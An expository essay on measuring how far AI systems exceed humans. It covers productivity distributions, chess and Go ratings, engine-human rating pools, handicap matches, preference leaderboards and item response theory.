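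The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Beck, Beatty and Sackett accepted that the variables in the 2012 study were far from normal, and in later work O'Boyle and Aguinis call those variables "productivity" instead of "performance". Someone comparing an AI with people also has to choose between measuring performance and measuring productivity. Totals that depend on opportunity are a bad measure of how well the AI works, but they may be the right measure of how much it will produce.

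### Which jobs have heavy tails

Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues (2016), in *Cumulative Advantage*, extended the collection to 229 datasets by adding film-makers, bank tellers, call-centre staff and manual workers. They used the methods of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman to estimate a power-law exponent for each dataset and test the fit. The fit covers only the part of the distribution above a cutoff that the method sets. For urologists, the cutoff is 12 articles, while the median urologist in the data wrote one.

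The average exponent is 2.35 (3.35 in the paper's notation, which is for the density curve). That is above the 2 needed for a finite SD, but about a third of the datasets are below 2, including most of the award nominations and many of the research fields.

The average is also less informative than it looks. Around 100 of the 229 exponents are exactly 2.50, apparently because the fitting program by default searches no higher than that for whole-number data. The higher values all come from data with fractions or with numbers in the thousands. Many of the tails are therefore probably lighter than the table of exponents suggests. In 25 of the 54 research fields, the test also rejects a power law at the 5% level, even for the part of the data where it fits best.

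Aguinis and colleagues also asked what jobs with heavy tails have in common. They took scores for autonomy and complexity from a US government database of occupations. Coders, two of whom did not know the purpose of the study, rated three other features. A negative correlation in the first column below means a power law fits better, and a negative correlation in the second means the tail is heavier.

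| Feature of the job | Correlation with misfit to a power law | Correlation with the exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Each further result costs less effort than the last | −0.50 | −0.28 |
| One person can take a large share of the opportunities | −0.67 | −0.31 |
| Autonomy | −0.44 | −0.22 |
| Complexity | −0.15 | −0.07 |
| A low ceiling on what one person can produce | 0.72 | 0.23 |

A travel agent with regular customers illustrates the first feature, because a repeat booking takes less work than finding a new client. The correlation between complexity and the exponent is not statistically significant. This matters for AI because people often expect the largest gaps between workers in the most intellectually demanding jobs. In these data, heavy tails are much more strongly associated with having no ceiling and being able to capture opportunities than with complexity. The correlations with the exponent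 are all weak, though the limit in the fitting program may have weakened them. The evidence is also thinner than one might expect from 229 datasets, since 54 of them are research fields and 38 are legislatures.

One reviewer suspected that the tails came from mixing beginners with veterans. To check this, Aguinis and colleagues grouped college football players by year of study and found an average exponent of 2.23, close to that of the main data. The groups had 5 to 121 players, too few to conclude much about a tail.

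### Power laws against their rivals

Joo and colleagues reanalyzed the same 229 datasets and compared seven distributions instead of assuming a power law. They sorted the distributions into four classes and paired each class with one process that could produce it.

| Class | Process that would produce it |
|---|---|
| Pure power law | A few people have unpredictable, extremely large jumps in output |
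| Lognormal | Past output raises future output, so gains grow with success |
| Exponential tail | Some people steadily add more than others in each period |
| Symmetric or nearly so, such as the normal | Something reduces the differences between people |

Exponential tails were the likely dominant shape in 75% of the datasets. This class includes power laws with an exponential cutoff, which look like power laws over some range and then fall off faster.

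This makes SDs easier to use, because every distribution with an exponential tail has a finite SD. The best human is also a steadier reference point than under a power law. Under a purely exponential distribution, a population ten times larger has a best performer about 2.3 SDs further above the mean. That shift is much larger than under a normal curve, but the SD does not grow with sample size the way it does under the heaviest power laws.

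Inferring the cause of a distribution from its shape is less reliable. Joo and colleagues treat the four processes as mutually exclusive, but a lognormal distribution can arise without feedback from past success, for example if output is the product of several abilities. Daniel and Todd reviewed this literature in *How much does performance differ between people?* and gave little weight to its specific claims because they doubted the statistical methods. They think it is easy to tell heavy tails from light ones but hard to tell a lognormal distribution from a power law, and they advise caution about extrapolating either beyond the data.

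### The share of the top 1%

Daniel and Todd prefer to measure the share of total output that comes from the top 1% of people, which avoids choosing a distribution. This share varies widely. In simpler jobs, such as cook or mail carrier, they put it at 3–3.7%. Start-ups are at the other extreme. About 1% of the founders in a sample from the start-up investor Y Combinator hold 80% of the equity, according to 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?*, a summary of the same review.

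The 3% figure for simpler jobs is probably too high. The top 1% of a normal distribution average 2.67 SDs above the mean, so they would produce 3% of the total only if the SD were 75% of the mean, and then about one worker in eleven would have negative output. The manual workers in the 2016 data differ much less. Among 40 assemblers of electrical fixtures, the SD was 20% of the mean, so on a normal curve the top 1% would produce about 1.5% of the output.

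If founders' equity follows a power law, the share implies an exponent of about 1.05 and therefore an infinite standard deviation. The researchers' share, 10%, is much closer to the assemblers' than to the founders'. 80,000 Hours adds that tails often get heavier among higher performers, so the top 1% of scientists differ from each other more than scientists in general do. Comparing an AI with an elite group would therefore not avoid heavy tails.

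People claim huge differences in output most often for programmers, but the evidence is poor. Daniel and Todd found many assertions that the best programmers produce ten times as much as the average one, and a newspaper report that a Google executive put the gap in value at 300 times. A widely read Netflix presentation gives the tenfold figure for creative work without a source. Daniel and Todd think that some software engineers do have ten times the output of others. But the spread implied by a ratio of best to average depends on how many people the best is drawn from. If output is lognormal, the best of a million people produces ten times as much as the median when σ = 0.48, while the best of a hundred does so only when σ is about 1.

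### Wechsler's narrow range

The psychologist David Wechsler, who later created the best-known adult intelligence tests, argued in a 1935 book that people differ surprisingly little. He collected measurements in physical units, such as running speed, and compared people near the top and bottom of a thousand. The best usually had only two or three times as much as the worst. A review of the book, *The Range of Human Capacities*, quotes his opening observation that the range of abilities "appears well nigh limitless" when we compare Einstein or Shakespeare with ordinary people.

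Records of manual work from the middle of the century look similar, although the samples are small.

| Workers | Number | Lowest | Highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sorters (pounds per hour) | 18 | 66 | 106 | 1.6 |
| Card punch operators (cards per hour) | 113 | 165 | 341 | 2.1 |
| Electrical fixture assemblers (fixtures) | 40 | 40 | 110 | 2.8 |
| Toll-ticket sorters (tickets) | 13 | 610 | 2,098 | 3.4 |
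| Typists (words per minute, adjusted for errors) | 43 | 10 | 63 | 6.3 |

These figures come from the datasets that Aguinis and colleagues assembled. The narrow spread may be partly artificial. O'Boyle and Aguinis point out that assembly lines, quotas and union limits held output close to the average, and that workers in some factories bullied colleagues who produced too much.

When the range is this narrow, the choice of scale matters much less. Suppose the best of a thousand people has twice as much of some capacity as the worst, and the median person is midway between them on a log scale, so the best has 1.41 times as much as the median. An AI with twice as much as the best then has a gap multiple of 3.4 on the raw scale and exactly 2 on the log scale. Both reach the threshold of 2 for superintelligence, whereas in the earlier example of lognormal output with σ = 1, the threshold was met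 on only one of the two scales.

Wechsler extended his argument to intelligence, where it is much less secure. *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, a post from psychologist Eric Turkheimer's research project Genetics and Human Agency, describes how Wechsler started from the literal meaning of "capacity" as volume, such as that of the skull or lungs. The post disagrees with his conclusion and treats the chapter as a turning point in the history of IQ testing. Lung capacity is measured in litres, but intelligence has no such unit, so a claim that its range is narrow has no agreed meaning.

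### How small differences become large ones

People who differ two- or threefold in each ability can differ a hundredfold in output, partly because the effects of their abilities multiply. A researcher's output might depend on choosing good problems, working quickly, writing clearly and persuading others to help, and someone hopeless at any one of these produces little.

When output is the product of several independent abilities, it varies much less between people than the product of the abilities' ranges. Suppose there are ten such abilities, each roughly lognormal, and the best of a thousand people has three times as much of each as the worst. Someone who was best at all ten would produce about 59,000 times as much as someone who was worst at all ten, but a group of a thousand contains no such people. The person with the highest output would produce only about 32 times as much as the person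 with the lowest, and the SD of log output would be 0.56.

If people who are strong in one of these abilities tend to be strong in the others, the spread is much larger. With a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of abilities, the SD of log output rises to about 1.1, and the best of a thousand produces about 800 times as much as the worst. That is close to the spread among the published researchers above. The match shows that Wechsler's narrow ranges are compatible with the long tails of research output, but not that research works this way, since the ten abilities are invented. Jobs with many steps, any of which can fail, work similarly, as the earlier 50-step example showed.

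In *Extremes, Outliers, and GOATs*, Downey tries to explain why some performers are so far ahead, and argues that even chess skill is lognormal. Given a player a certain distance above average, one can find a second who beats the first over 90% of the time, a third who beats the second as often, a fourth who beats the third, and a world champion who beats the fourth almost 90% of the time. If chess skill followed a normal curve, hardly anyone would be substantially better than the first player.

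Cumulative advantage can produce large differences in output even when abilities stay the same. Aguinis and colleagues give the example of the best receiver in an American football team. Because he has caught passes before, the quarterback throws to him more often, and his total rises although he gets no faster and no better at catching. Similarly, a researcher with early successes finds it easier to attract productive co-authors, and editors may favor a familiar name. Joo and colleagues' results suggest that this feedback is not usually the main cause. In most of their datasets, steady differences in how much people produced per year were enough to explain the gaps in total output.

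Markets can magnify differences further. In the discussion of Daniel and Todd's review, one reader pointed out that almost nobody buys the tenth-best economics textbook, while a local landscaping company doesn't need the best landscaper in the world. A book can be sold any number of times without further work by its author, so a slightly better book can take most of the sales. Among bestselling authors, the top 1% stay on the *New York Times* list more than 25 times as long as the median. Another reader made the same point about science, where if everyone cites the best paper on a topic, its author may get a thousand more citations than someone whose paper is nearly as good.

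Luck is the last of these causes and the hardest to measure. 80,000 Hours notes that lottery winnings have a very heavy tail, although every ticket has the same chance. The test for luck is whether anyone can predict who will do well. In research they can to some extent, since scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later publications, and early output predicts lifetime output. The success of inventions is also partly predictable. According to figures cited by another reader of the review, 55% of the inventions that got a Canadian advisory service's highest rating succeeded commercially, and none of those with the lowest rating did. But Daniel and Todd stress that such correlations are compatible with either a thin or a heavy tail in predicted performance. Their best guess is that the tail is heavy in complex work whose results can scale up, though the review left them slightly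 less confident of this than before.

The person with the highest recorded output got there partly by luck. A novelist who sold ten times as many books as the runner-up in one year would probably lose some of that lead if the year were rerun. An AI that matched what this novelist would sell in a typical rerun would therefore appear to fall short of the best human.

### Which records can supply a unit

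The next table shows a hypothetical AI that produces twice as much as the best person in six of the datasets collected by Aguinis and colleagues.

| What the people produced | Best person, in multiples of the median | AI's lead over the best, in SDs | Gap multiple, raw | Gap multiple, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical fixtures assembled | 1.6 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Calls per hour in a call centre | 1.9 | 6.8 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
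| Revenue per hour in the same call centre | 6.7 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| US cinema revenue of film directors | 44 | 12 | 1.02 | 0.18 |
| Career points in professional basketball | 58 | 8.9 | 1.02 | 0.17 |
| Articles by geneticists | 120 | 55 | 1.01 | 0.14 |

The SD is a usable unit in the first two rows, where people differ by modest factors, the best person is about 3 SDs above the mean, and adding one more worker would hardly change the spread. The same is true of sprint speeds, typing speeds and most measures of routine work over a fixed period. Raw units and logarithms still give different gap multiples, but neither result is absurd.

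Revenue and article counts need a log scale. On the raw scale, the AI's lead over the best geneticist is 55 SDs, mainly because the best geneticist is already 54 SDs above the mean. On the log scale, doubling the output of someone who has produced 120 times the median is a small step. However, the logarithm of zero is undefined, so anyone who produced nothing has to be excluded. These data already omit researchers who never published in a leading journal, and including them would require a different measure or an arbitrary small number in place of zero.

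For directors' revenue, basketball careers and founders' equity, changing the scale doesn't solve the problem, because much of the spread comes from factors other than the person. A film's revenue also depends on its budget, stars and marketing. *The Elusive Linkage Between CEO Pay and Corporate Performance* (2017) makes this objection to a study by Aguinis and colleagues that found a power law in chief executives' performance. It accepts that the study's hypotheses are probably true, but argues that the data can't establish a power law, because a company's results also depend on outside conditions. An AI that ran a company worth twice as much as the most valuable human-run one might be a far better manager, or a slightly better one in a larger market.

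## Contests: Elo-style ratings in games and model comparisons

The result of a chess game depends on little except the two players, who start with the same pieces and the same amount of time, whereas a company's value depends on its market as well as its manager. People and machines can also play each other directly, and in chess machines have been ahead for about twenty years. But a win only shows who did better in one game, so measuring how much stronger one player is than another requires a model of how the chance of winning depends on strength.

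### From odds to rating points

The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each player a positive strength s and assumes that

chance that A beats B = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

The odds of A beating B are then s_A to s_B. Odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at 10 to 1 and B beats C at 10 to 1, A should beat C at 100 to 1.

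Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, put these strengths on a log scale. In their modern form, a player's rating R is 400 × log₁₀(s) plus a constant. Substituting this into the formula above gives

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a draw counts as half a win.

| Rating difference | Odds | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
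| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

A difference of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1 anywhere on the scale. Stretching one part of the scale would make the predictions there wrong, so Elo ratings have real intervals, unlike percentiles. Their zero is arbitrary because adding the same constant to every rating leaves all the predictions unchanged, as *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) notes. Gap multiples don't need a true zero, so they are well defined on this scale.

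Gap multiples are equally well defined on the scale of strengths, but their values there are very different. Suppose the median player has a rating of 1500, the best human 2800 and an engine 3600. The engine's gap multiple in rating points is 800/1,300, or 0.62. The best human has 1,778 times the median player's strength, and the engine has 100 times the best human's, so the gap multiple in strengths is 99. Both scales give the same predictions of results, so the conflict between raw and log output from the earlier sections arises here too, even though the model fits perfectly.

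Winning odds also depend on the format of the contest. If one player wins 60% of single games against another, the rating difference is 70 points. If they play 25-game matches and only the match result counts, the same player wins 85% of the matches, a difference of 296 points, even though neither player has improved. Longer matches stretch large differences more than small ones, so they also change the ratio of one difference to another. A player who wins 90% of single games is 382 points ahead, but in matches the lead is about 2,700 points, a sevenfold increase compared with fourfold for the 60% player. A rating difference describes who wins under certain rules, and treating it as an amount of skill takes a further assumption.

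### The best human and the best engines

In December 2026 Magnus Carlsen led the world rankings of FIDE, the international chess federation, with 2804 points, his lowest rating since 2010 (ChessBase, *FIDE ratings*, 2026). Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were 12 points behind. The highest human rating ever is Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800, an average player at 1500 and professional level at 2200.

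Estimates of the SD of human ratings depend on which part of the distribution they come from. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, divides 2,000 points by seven to get an SD of about 300 points. The upper part of the distribution gives smaller estimates. *Giraffe* (2015) reports that about 5.3% of rated tournament players were above 2300 and 0.68% above 2500. On a normal curve those two levels are 0.85 SDs apart, so one SD would be about 235 points. Closer to the top, ChessStats' *Top Standard Chess Players* (2026) counts about 297,000 active players and gives average ratings of 2683 for the top 100 and 2778 for the top ten. On a normal curve those averages would be 0.55 SDs apart, so one SD would be about 170 points.

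The two sets of figures are eleven years apart, but both suggest that ratings thin out quickly at the top. Chess ratings therefore don't have the heavy tails of book sales or research papers. One reason is that ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so if ratings are roughly normal, playing strength is roughly lognormal.

Engines have their own rating lists. The best known come from CCRL, a group of volunteers who play engines against each other. The leading engine, Stockfish, has about 3650 points on CCRL's list for slower games. An older version of Stockfish has 3792 on the list for very fast games (CCRL's blitz list, 2026). *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 ratings of 4093 in one form of chess with shuffled starting positions and 3829 in another. These two ratings of the same program differ by 264 points, which is about the gap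 between Carlsen and an ordinary grandmaster.

Comparing Stockfish's rating of 3650 with Carlsen's 2804 assumes that the two numbers are on the same scale. If they are, Stockfish is 846 points ahead, which is 2.8 SDs with an SD of 300 points and 5.0 SDs with an SD of 170.

### Two pools with few games between them

Chess players get their official ratings from games against other people, while engines on CCRL's lists get theirs from games against other engines. Lichess, a free chess site, explains that ratings only compare players within one pool. *Giraffe* pointed out in 2015 that people and computers had played too few official games against each other to link their ratings accurately.

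A match between Carlsen and Stockfish would be of limited help in measuring the gap between them. At a difference of 1,200 Elo points, the weaker player scores about one point in 1,000 games. If Carlsen lost all 100 games of a match, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that Stockfish leads by at least 600 Elo points. Establishing a lead of at least 1,200 this way would take 3,000 straight losses.

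Ordinary rating updates would be slower still. After each game, a player's rating changes by the difference between the actual and expected score, multiplied by a constant K. FIDE's K is 10, according to *On the Probability of Magnus Carlsen reaching 2900* (2022). An engine that leads its opponent by 1,200 points would gain 0.01 points for a win and lose 5 for a draw. If the two started with equal ratings, the engine would need about 8,700 consecutive wins to build that lead.

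Intermediate players greatly reduce the number of games needed. If two of them divide the 1,200 points into three steps of 400, and each neighbouring pair plays 300 games without draws, the total difference has a standard error of about 60 points after 900 games. A direct match would need about 8,300 games for the same precision. *Achieving the Highest Possible Elo Rating* (2022) proves a lower bound on the number of games needed to reach a high rating, even with a choice of opponents. For standard Elo ratings, this bound grows roughly as the cube of the rating.

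CCRL's blitz list is a chain of this kind. It links 2,782 programs through almost two million games, and the average opponent of its top engine is only 76 points weaker. The method relies on odds multiplying along the chain, and between engines and people they don't seem to multiply as the model predicts. Laskos, in *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, uses this rule of thumb:

human-scale rating = 0.70 × CCRL rating + 840

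By this rule, Stockfish's 3650 becomes 3395, and its lead over Carlsen falls from 846 points to 591. In the same discussion, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and engine developer, supports the rule with results from his own matches. Engine lists put his program Komodo about 300 points above the older Rybka, but against grandmasters it did only about 200 points better. He suspects openings are part of the reason, because engine testers pick them at random, while a weaker human often steers towards a draw.

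The data are too limited to settle how engine ratings convert to human ones. Laskos's rule converts a CCRL rating of 3600 to 3360, while another participant's formula gives 3130. Kaufman objects that the second formula would make 100 points between top engines worth only a dozen or so on the human scale. Computer Chess Index (2026), which rates engines only against each other, has entered bots on Lichess to link its scale to the Lichess scale. In its provisional fit, about 1.8 of its points equal one Lichess point, so the two scales differ in their units as well as their zeros.

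Engine lists also disagree at human playing strength, where they need to be linked to human ratings. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, Kaufman notes that CCRL and a rival list, CEGT, roughly agree near 3500 but differ by 200 to 250 points for engines as good as strong amateurs. He blames the statistical programs used to calculate the ratings. Another participant cites the engine Rebel Century, which drew a four-game match in 2001 with Loek van Wely, rated 2714. CCRL rated the engine 2543 and CEGT 2379. Four games are weak evidence, but at CEGT's rating the engine should have scored only about half a point out of four.

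### Draws and perfect play

Because a draw counts as half a win, frequent draws pull scores towards 50% and rating differences towards zero. Suppose one engine beats another ten times for every loss. Without draws, it is 400 points ahead. If the two draw 80% of their games, it scores 58% and is only 57 points ahead. An engine that never loses but draws nine games out of ten leads by 35 points.

The best engines are close to this situation. On CCRL's blitz list, most of the top engines draw 75–90% of their games, while engines near 2500 draw about a quarter. Schröder reports in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* that Stockfish 18 won 8,829 games, drew 16,773 and lost 1,398 against other strong engines. Its score of 63.8% is equivalent to a lead of 98 points. If we exclude draws, its odds of winning are 6.3 to 1, equivalent to a lead of 320 points.

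Chess engine developers count results by pairs of games as well as by single games. In each pair, the engines play the same opening twice and swap sides. Stockfish's developers say that version 19 is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18 and wins more than three times as many pairs as it loses. Winning three times as often as losing, with no draws, corresponds to a lead of 191 Elo points. The improvement is therefore about four times as large when measured by pairs won and lost as when measured by points per game.

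Draws also affect the human unit. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) finds that the share of draws in classical chess rose from about 24% before the pandemic to 28% after it, even between the same two players. Players rated 2000 now draw as often as players rated 2144 used to. The effect is extreme in correspondence chess, where players may consult engines. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) reports that the strongest players there find it so hard to gain an advantage that the old rating system barely distinguished between them.

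Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so a perfect player would have a finite rating as long as people sometimes drew against it. If Carlsen drew one game in 50 and lost the rest, he would score 1%, and the perfect player would be rated about 3600. One draw in 500 would put the rating at about 4000. In ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, the company's co-founder Frederic Friedel suggests roughly 4000 on the human scale for an essentially unbeatable machine. Estimates extrapolated from how players' errors shrink as their ratings rise have come out below 3600, although they relied on an older engine to identify the errors.

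None of these estimates can be firm, because nobody has a perfect chess player to test. Two players who never made a losing mistake could also have different ratings if one set harder problems for human opponents. The board game Hex is simpler, since it has no draws and a program can play it perfectly on boards up to 9×9. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* sets that program's rating to zero and measures every other player by how far below zero its rating is.

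### Twice the gap

The forecasters' definition of superintelligence requires a gap multiple of at least 2. The next table applies this threshold to chess, using four different medians. It gives gap multiples for Stockfish at its listed rating of 3650, Stockfish at the 3395 from Laskos's rule, and perfect play at 4000.

| Median | Rating needed to qualify | Stockfish, as listed | Stockfish, converted | Perfect play |
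|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average player (1500) | 5412 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Professional level (2200) | 4012 | 1.4 | 0.98 | 1.98 |
| Grandmaster level (2500) | 3412 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Average of the top 100 (2683) | 3046 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 9.9 |

If the median is an average player, even a perfect chess player would not be superintelligent at chess. An engine would qualify only if Carlsen drew just one game in about 1.7 million against it. If the reference group is grandmasters, Stockfish qualifies at its listed rating but falls just short once that rating is converted.

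Chess, like the exam on which the best person got 98%, may leave too little room above the best human for a large gap multiple. If so, an engine with a low gap multiple could be close to mastering the game rather than only slightly superhuman.

### Handicaps as a second ruler

Another way to measure a lead is to give the weaker player a head start and find how large it must be to make the contest even. This takes far fewer games than estimating a rating, because results near 50% are the most informative.

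In handicap Go, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. Amateur ranks are traditionally one stone apart, so the difference in rank gives the number of handicap stones. Professional ranks are closer together, and Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, notes that the top ranks seem more tightly spaced than the lower ones. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* recounts that in 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone handicap. A stone is worth more rating points between strong players because they make fewer mistakes, so one extra stone decides more of their games.

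In chess, the stronger player can start without a piece as a handicap. The Leela Chess Zero team has built versions of its neural-network engine to play this way, and several grandmasters have played them. The table shows the grandmasters' scores converted into the engine's remaining rating lead after the handicap. A negative number means the human did better.

| Player | Piece the engine gave up | Speed | Human's score | Engine's remaining lead |
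|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awonder Liang | Knight | Blitz | 2 out of 10 | 241 |
| Awonder Liang | Knight | Slower games | 2.5 out of 4 | −89 |
| Joel Benjamin | Knight | Classical | 4 out of 7 | −50 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 2 out of 16 | 338 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | Blitz | 4.5 out of 14 | 130 |

Liang, rated 2687, was the highest-rated player on record to take knight odds from an engine, according to *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*. His results come from Leela Chess Zero's *leela vs gm joel benjamin* (2025), which was published before Benjamin's match. Benjamin's score comes from Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) and covers the first seven of his eight games. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports Nakamura's 2025 matches, including a drawn match in which the engine gave up its queen and each side had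 very little time.

The samples are small, but the speed of play clearly matters. The same opponent with the same extra knight went from 241 points behind in blitz to 89 ahead in slower games. Nakamura expected the change from a knight to a rook to help him more than it did, though the engine also got better hardware in between. At an event in Jerusalem in December 2025, nobody who started with an extra rook won a game with less than 97% accuracy, and some people lost with 92%, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Accuracy here measures how close a player's moves are to an engine's choices.

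By March 2026 the team was offering larger handicaps in public blitz games, including two knights, or a queen in exchange for one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) announced a $300 prize for the first titled player with an established blitz rating over 2500 to score more than half the points in 30 consecutive games at queen for knight.

Handicap games and ratings both show engines well ahead of humans, but there is no fixed rate for converting a handicap into rating points. CCRL's blitz list rates Leela at 3703, about 900 points above Nakamura's classical rating. Taken at face value, his handicap results against Leela make a knight worth about 570 points and a rook about 780. In classical chess, a knight was slightly more than enough for Benjamin to score evenly. If he played at about 2500 and Leela is as strong as Stockfish, that knight was worth 950 to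 1,200 points.

One reason for the mismatch is that giving odds is a different skill from playing normal chess. Sadler, a grandmaster who writes about engines, explains that in odds games finding the best moves matters much less than keeping the position tense, and that the engine often has to accept an even worse position to do so. The Leela team made its knight-odds bot much stronger with a network specialised for odds games, but that improvement doesn't measure how good the engine is at normal chess.

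A time handicap doesn't change the rules of the game. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11 would be level with the human champion if it had a thousandth of the champion's time. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, and Grace's 2015 figure for chess programs is a gain of 30 to 60 points per doubling of hardware. If time and hardware are interchangeable, Stockfish 11 was 300 to 600 points ahead of the champion. Its listed rating of about 3500 would put it 618 points above Carlsen's record, or 408 after Laskos's conversion. This rough agreement is better evidence for the converted scale than any of the piece-odds matches, although the developers' figure was only an estimate.

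### How long machines took to cross the human range

The time chess programs took to get from beginner to champion level is another measure of how wide the human range is. AI Impacts dates the first beginner-level program to 1957, with a rating of about 800, though it doubts the quality of the early figures. Programs passed champion level about 49 years later, in 2006, when Rybka reached 2902. The highest rating any person had achieved by then was Garry Kasparov's 2851. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but that doesn't count as the end point because winning one match didn't prove that it was stronger overall.

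Grace finds that Go programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner level to the top of the human range. They were better than human beginners by 1987, and AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in 2017. Five months later, a new version won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke Jie, which corresponds to a difference of 363 Elo points.

These long crossings count against an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, as summarised by Slate Star Codex, that AI might cross the gap between an average person and Einstein almost overnight because it is trivial compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. Chess machines improved no faster inside the human range than beyond it, gaining about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 from then until 2020, when the best engine reached 3558. If perfect play is near 4000, the human range takes up more than 60% of the scale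 from beginner to perfect play.

Part of this width comes from including beginners. AI Impacts found that programs played at beginner level almost as soon as they could play at all, and Slate Star Codex suggests that the worst human players may be nearly as bad as possible. At the average pace, the crossing would have taken about 16 years from professional level and about nine from grandmaster level. Crossing times also depend on how much money, hardware and research go into a problem, so the chess results show only that the human range was wide compared with a year of progress at that time.

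### When the strongest player loses to a weaker one

Grace uses the 89–11 result to work out when AI became superhuman at Go. If the version of AlphaGo that faced Ke Jie would have beaten him in more than 11% of games, the later version should beat him more than half the time. This reasoning multiplies the odds from one matchup by the odds from the next, so it depends on transitivity, the assumption that anyone who beats B by enough will also beat the players B beats. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* calls this assumption the central limitation of Elo ratings. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock, one who always chooses paper and one who always chooses scissors would all get the same rating, although every game between them has a certain winner.

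In Go, for example, amateurs have beaten programs far stronger than any professional by steering the game into positions that the programs evaluate incorrectly. The same amateurs would lose to leading professionals, who lose to the programs.

The sum of the rating differences around a circle of players shows how badly a single scale can fail. Suppose the program beats the professional at 99 to 1, the professional beats the amateur at 99 to 1, and the amateur beats the program at 9 to 1. On any consistent scale the differences must sum to zero, but here they sum to 798 + 798 + 382, or 1,978 points. No set of ratings can predict all three results, so the program's lead over people depends on which people it plays and what they know about it.

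The program's rating still predicts results against opponents who play in the ordinary way, as nearly all do. But a rating is an average over a pool of opponents, so a high one can hide a weakness that a few opponents know how to exploit. Chess engines once had a similar weakness in closed positions, where people could build up an attack before the engine detected it.

### Ratings for language models

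Elo-style ratings can be used outside games. *AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats each test case as an opponent. A model that solves the case wins, and the case's rating rises when models fail it. This makes the method closely related to the statistical models that test designers use to infer ability from right and wrong answers.

In an example on planning a car's movements, the best AI has a rating of 2041 and a human expert has a rating of 2252. Mastery is set at 3071, the rating at which a system would succeed 99% of the time on a case with a difficulty of 2273. The human expert succeeds on that case about 47% of the time and the best AI about 17%. Putting people, systems and a target on one scale solves the problem of separate pools. However, once a system solves every test case, the data can't set an upper limit on its rating, as with an engine that wins every game.

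The best-known ratings of language models come from human preferences. On leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, a person types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The organisers fit a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and report the results on an Elo-like scale. A difference of 100 points predicts that voters will prefer the higher-rated model 64% of the time. They may prefer its answers because they are more accurate, or because they are longer, friendlier or better laid out.

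Voters can only reward differences they notice. If one model is always better, but voters can tell on only 20% of questions and choose at random on the rest, the better model wins 60% of the votes and leads by 70 points. Its lead is the same whether its answers are slightly better or contain discoveries no person could have made. Undetected differences compress the ratings much as draws do in chess. If both models solve every problem ordinary users bring, the votes will mostly reflect style. Expert voters would notice more, but even they couldn't judge between two proofs that no expert can follow.

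These leaderboards also lack human contestants. Without a median or best human to compare against, a model can lead another by 300 points without anyone knowing how either compares with people, and its gap multiple is undefined. Organisers could fix this by including answers written by people. The votes would place those writers on the same scale, but the voters' ability to tell the answers apart would limit a model's measured lead over the best writer.

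## Tests: latent scales fitted to right and wrong answers

Tests with known answers avoid one problem of preference votes, because the marking doesn't depend on a voter noticing which answer is better. People can also take the same test as an AI system. But the difference between two percentage scores is a poor measure of the difference in ability. Going from 50% to 60% may take more or less improvement than going from 89% to 99%, and the same system would score differently on a harder test.

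Test designers use item response theory (IRT), a family of models that infer a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from right and wrong answers. If such a model fits, it can place people and AI systems on the same latent scale even when they answered different questions.

### Estimating abilities and difficulties together

The simplest IRT model describes each question by one number, its difficulty b. For a test-taker with ability θ (theta),

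chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

This is called the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It is the Elo formula with a question in place of the opponent, and one unit of ability equals 174 Elo points. A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units, and 99.3% at five. The difference θ − b is the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer, or the log-odds.

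The two-parameter model gives each question a slope a as well, which measures how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With a slope of 2 instead of 1, someone whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly instead of 73%, and someone one unit below it has a 12% chance instead of 27%. A slope near zero means ability hardly matters, as with a question so badly worded that everyone guesses.

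Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance, so a program estimates both at once. It starts from a guess and adjusts all the numbers until the answers people gave are as probable as possible under the model. In the Rasch model, this happens when the expected number of right answers equals the actual number for every test-taker and every question.

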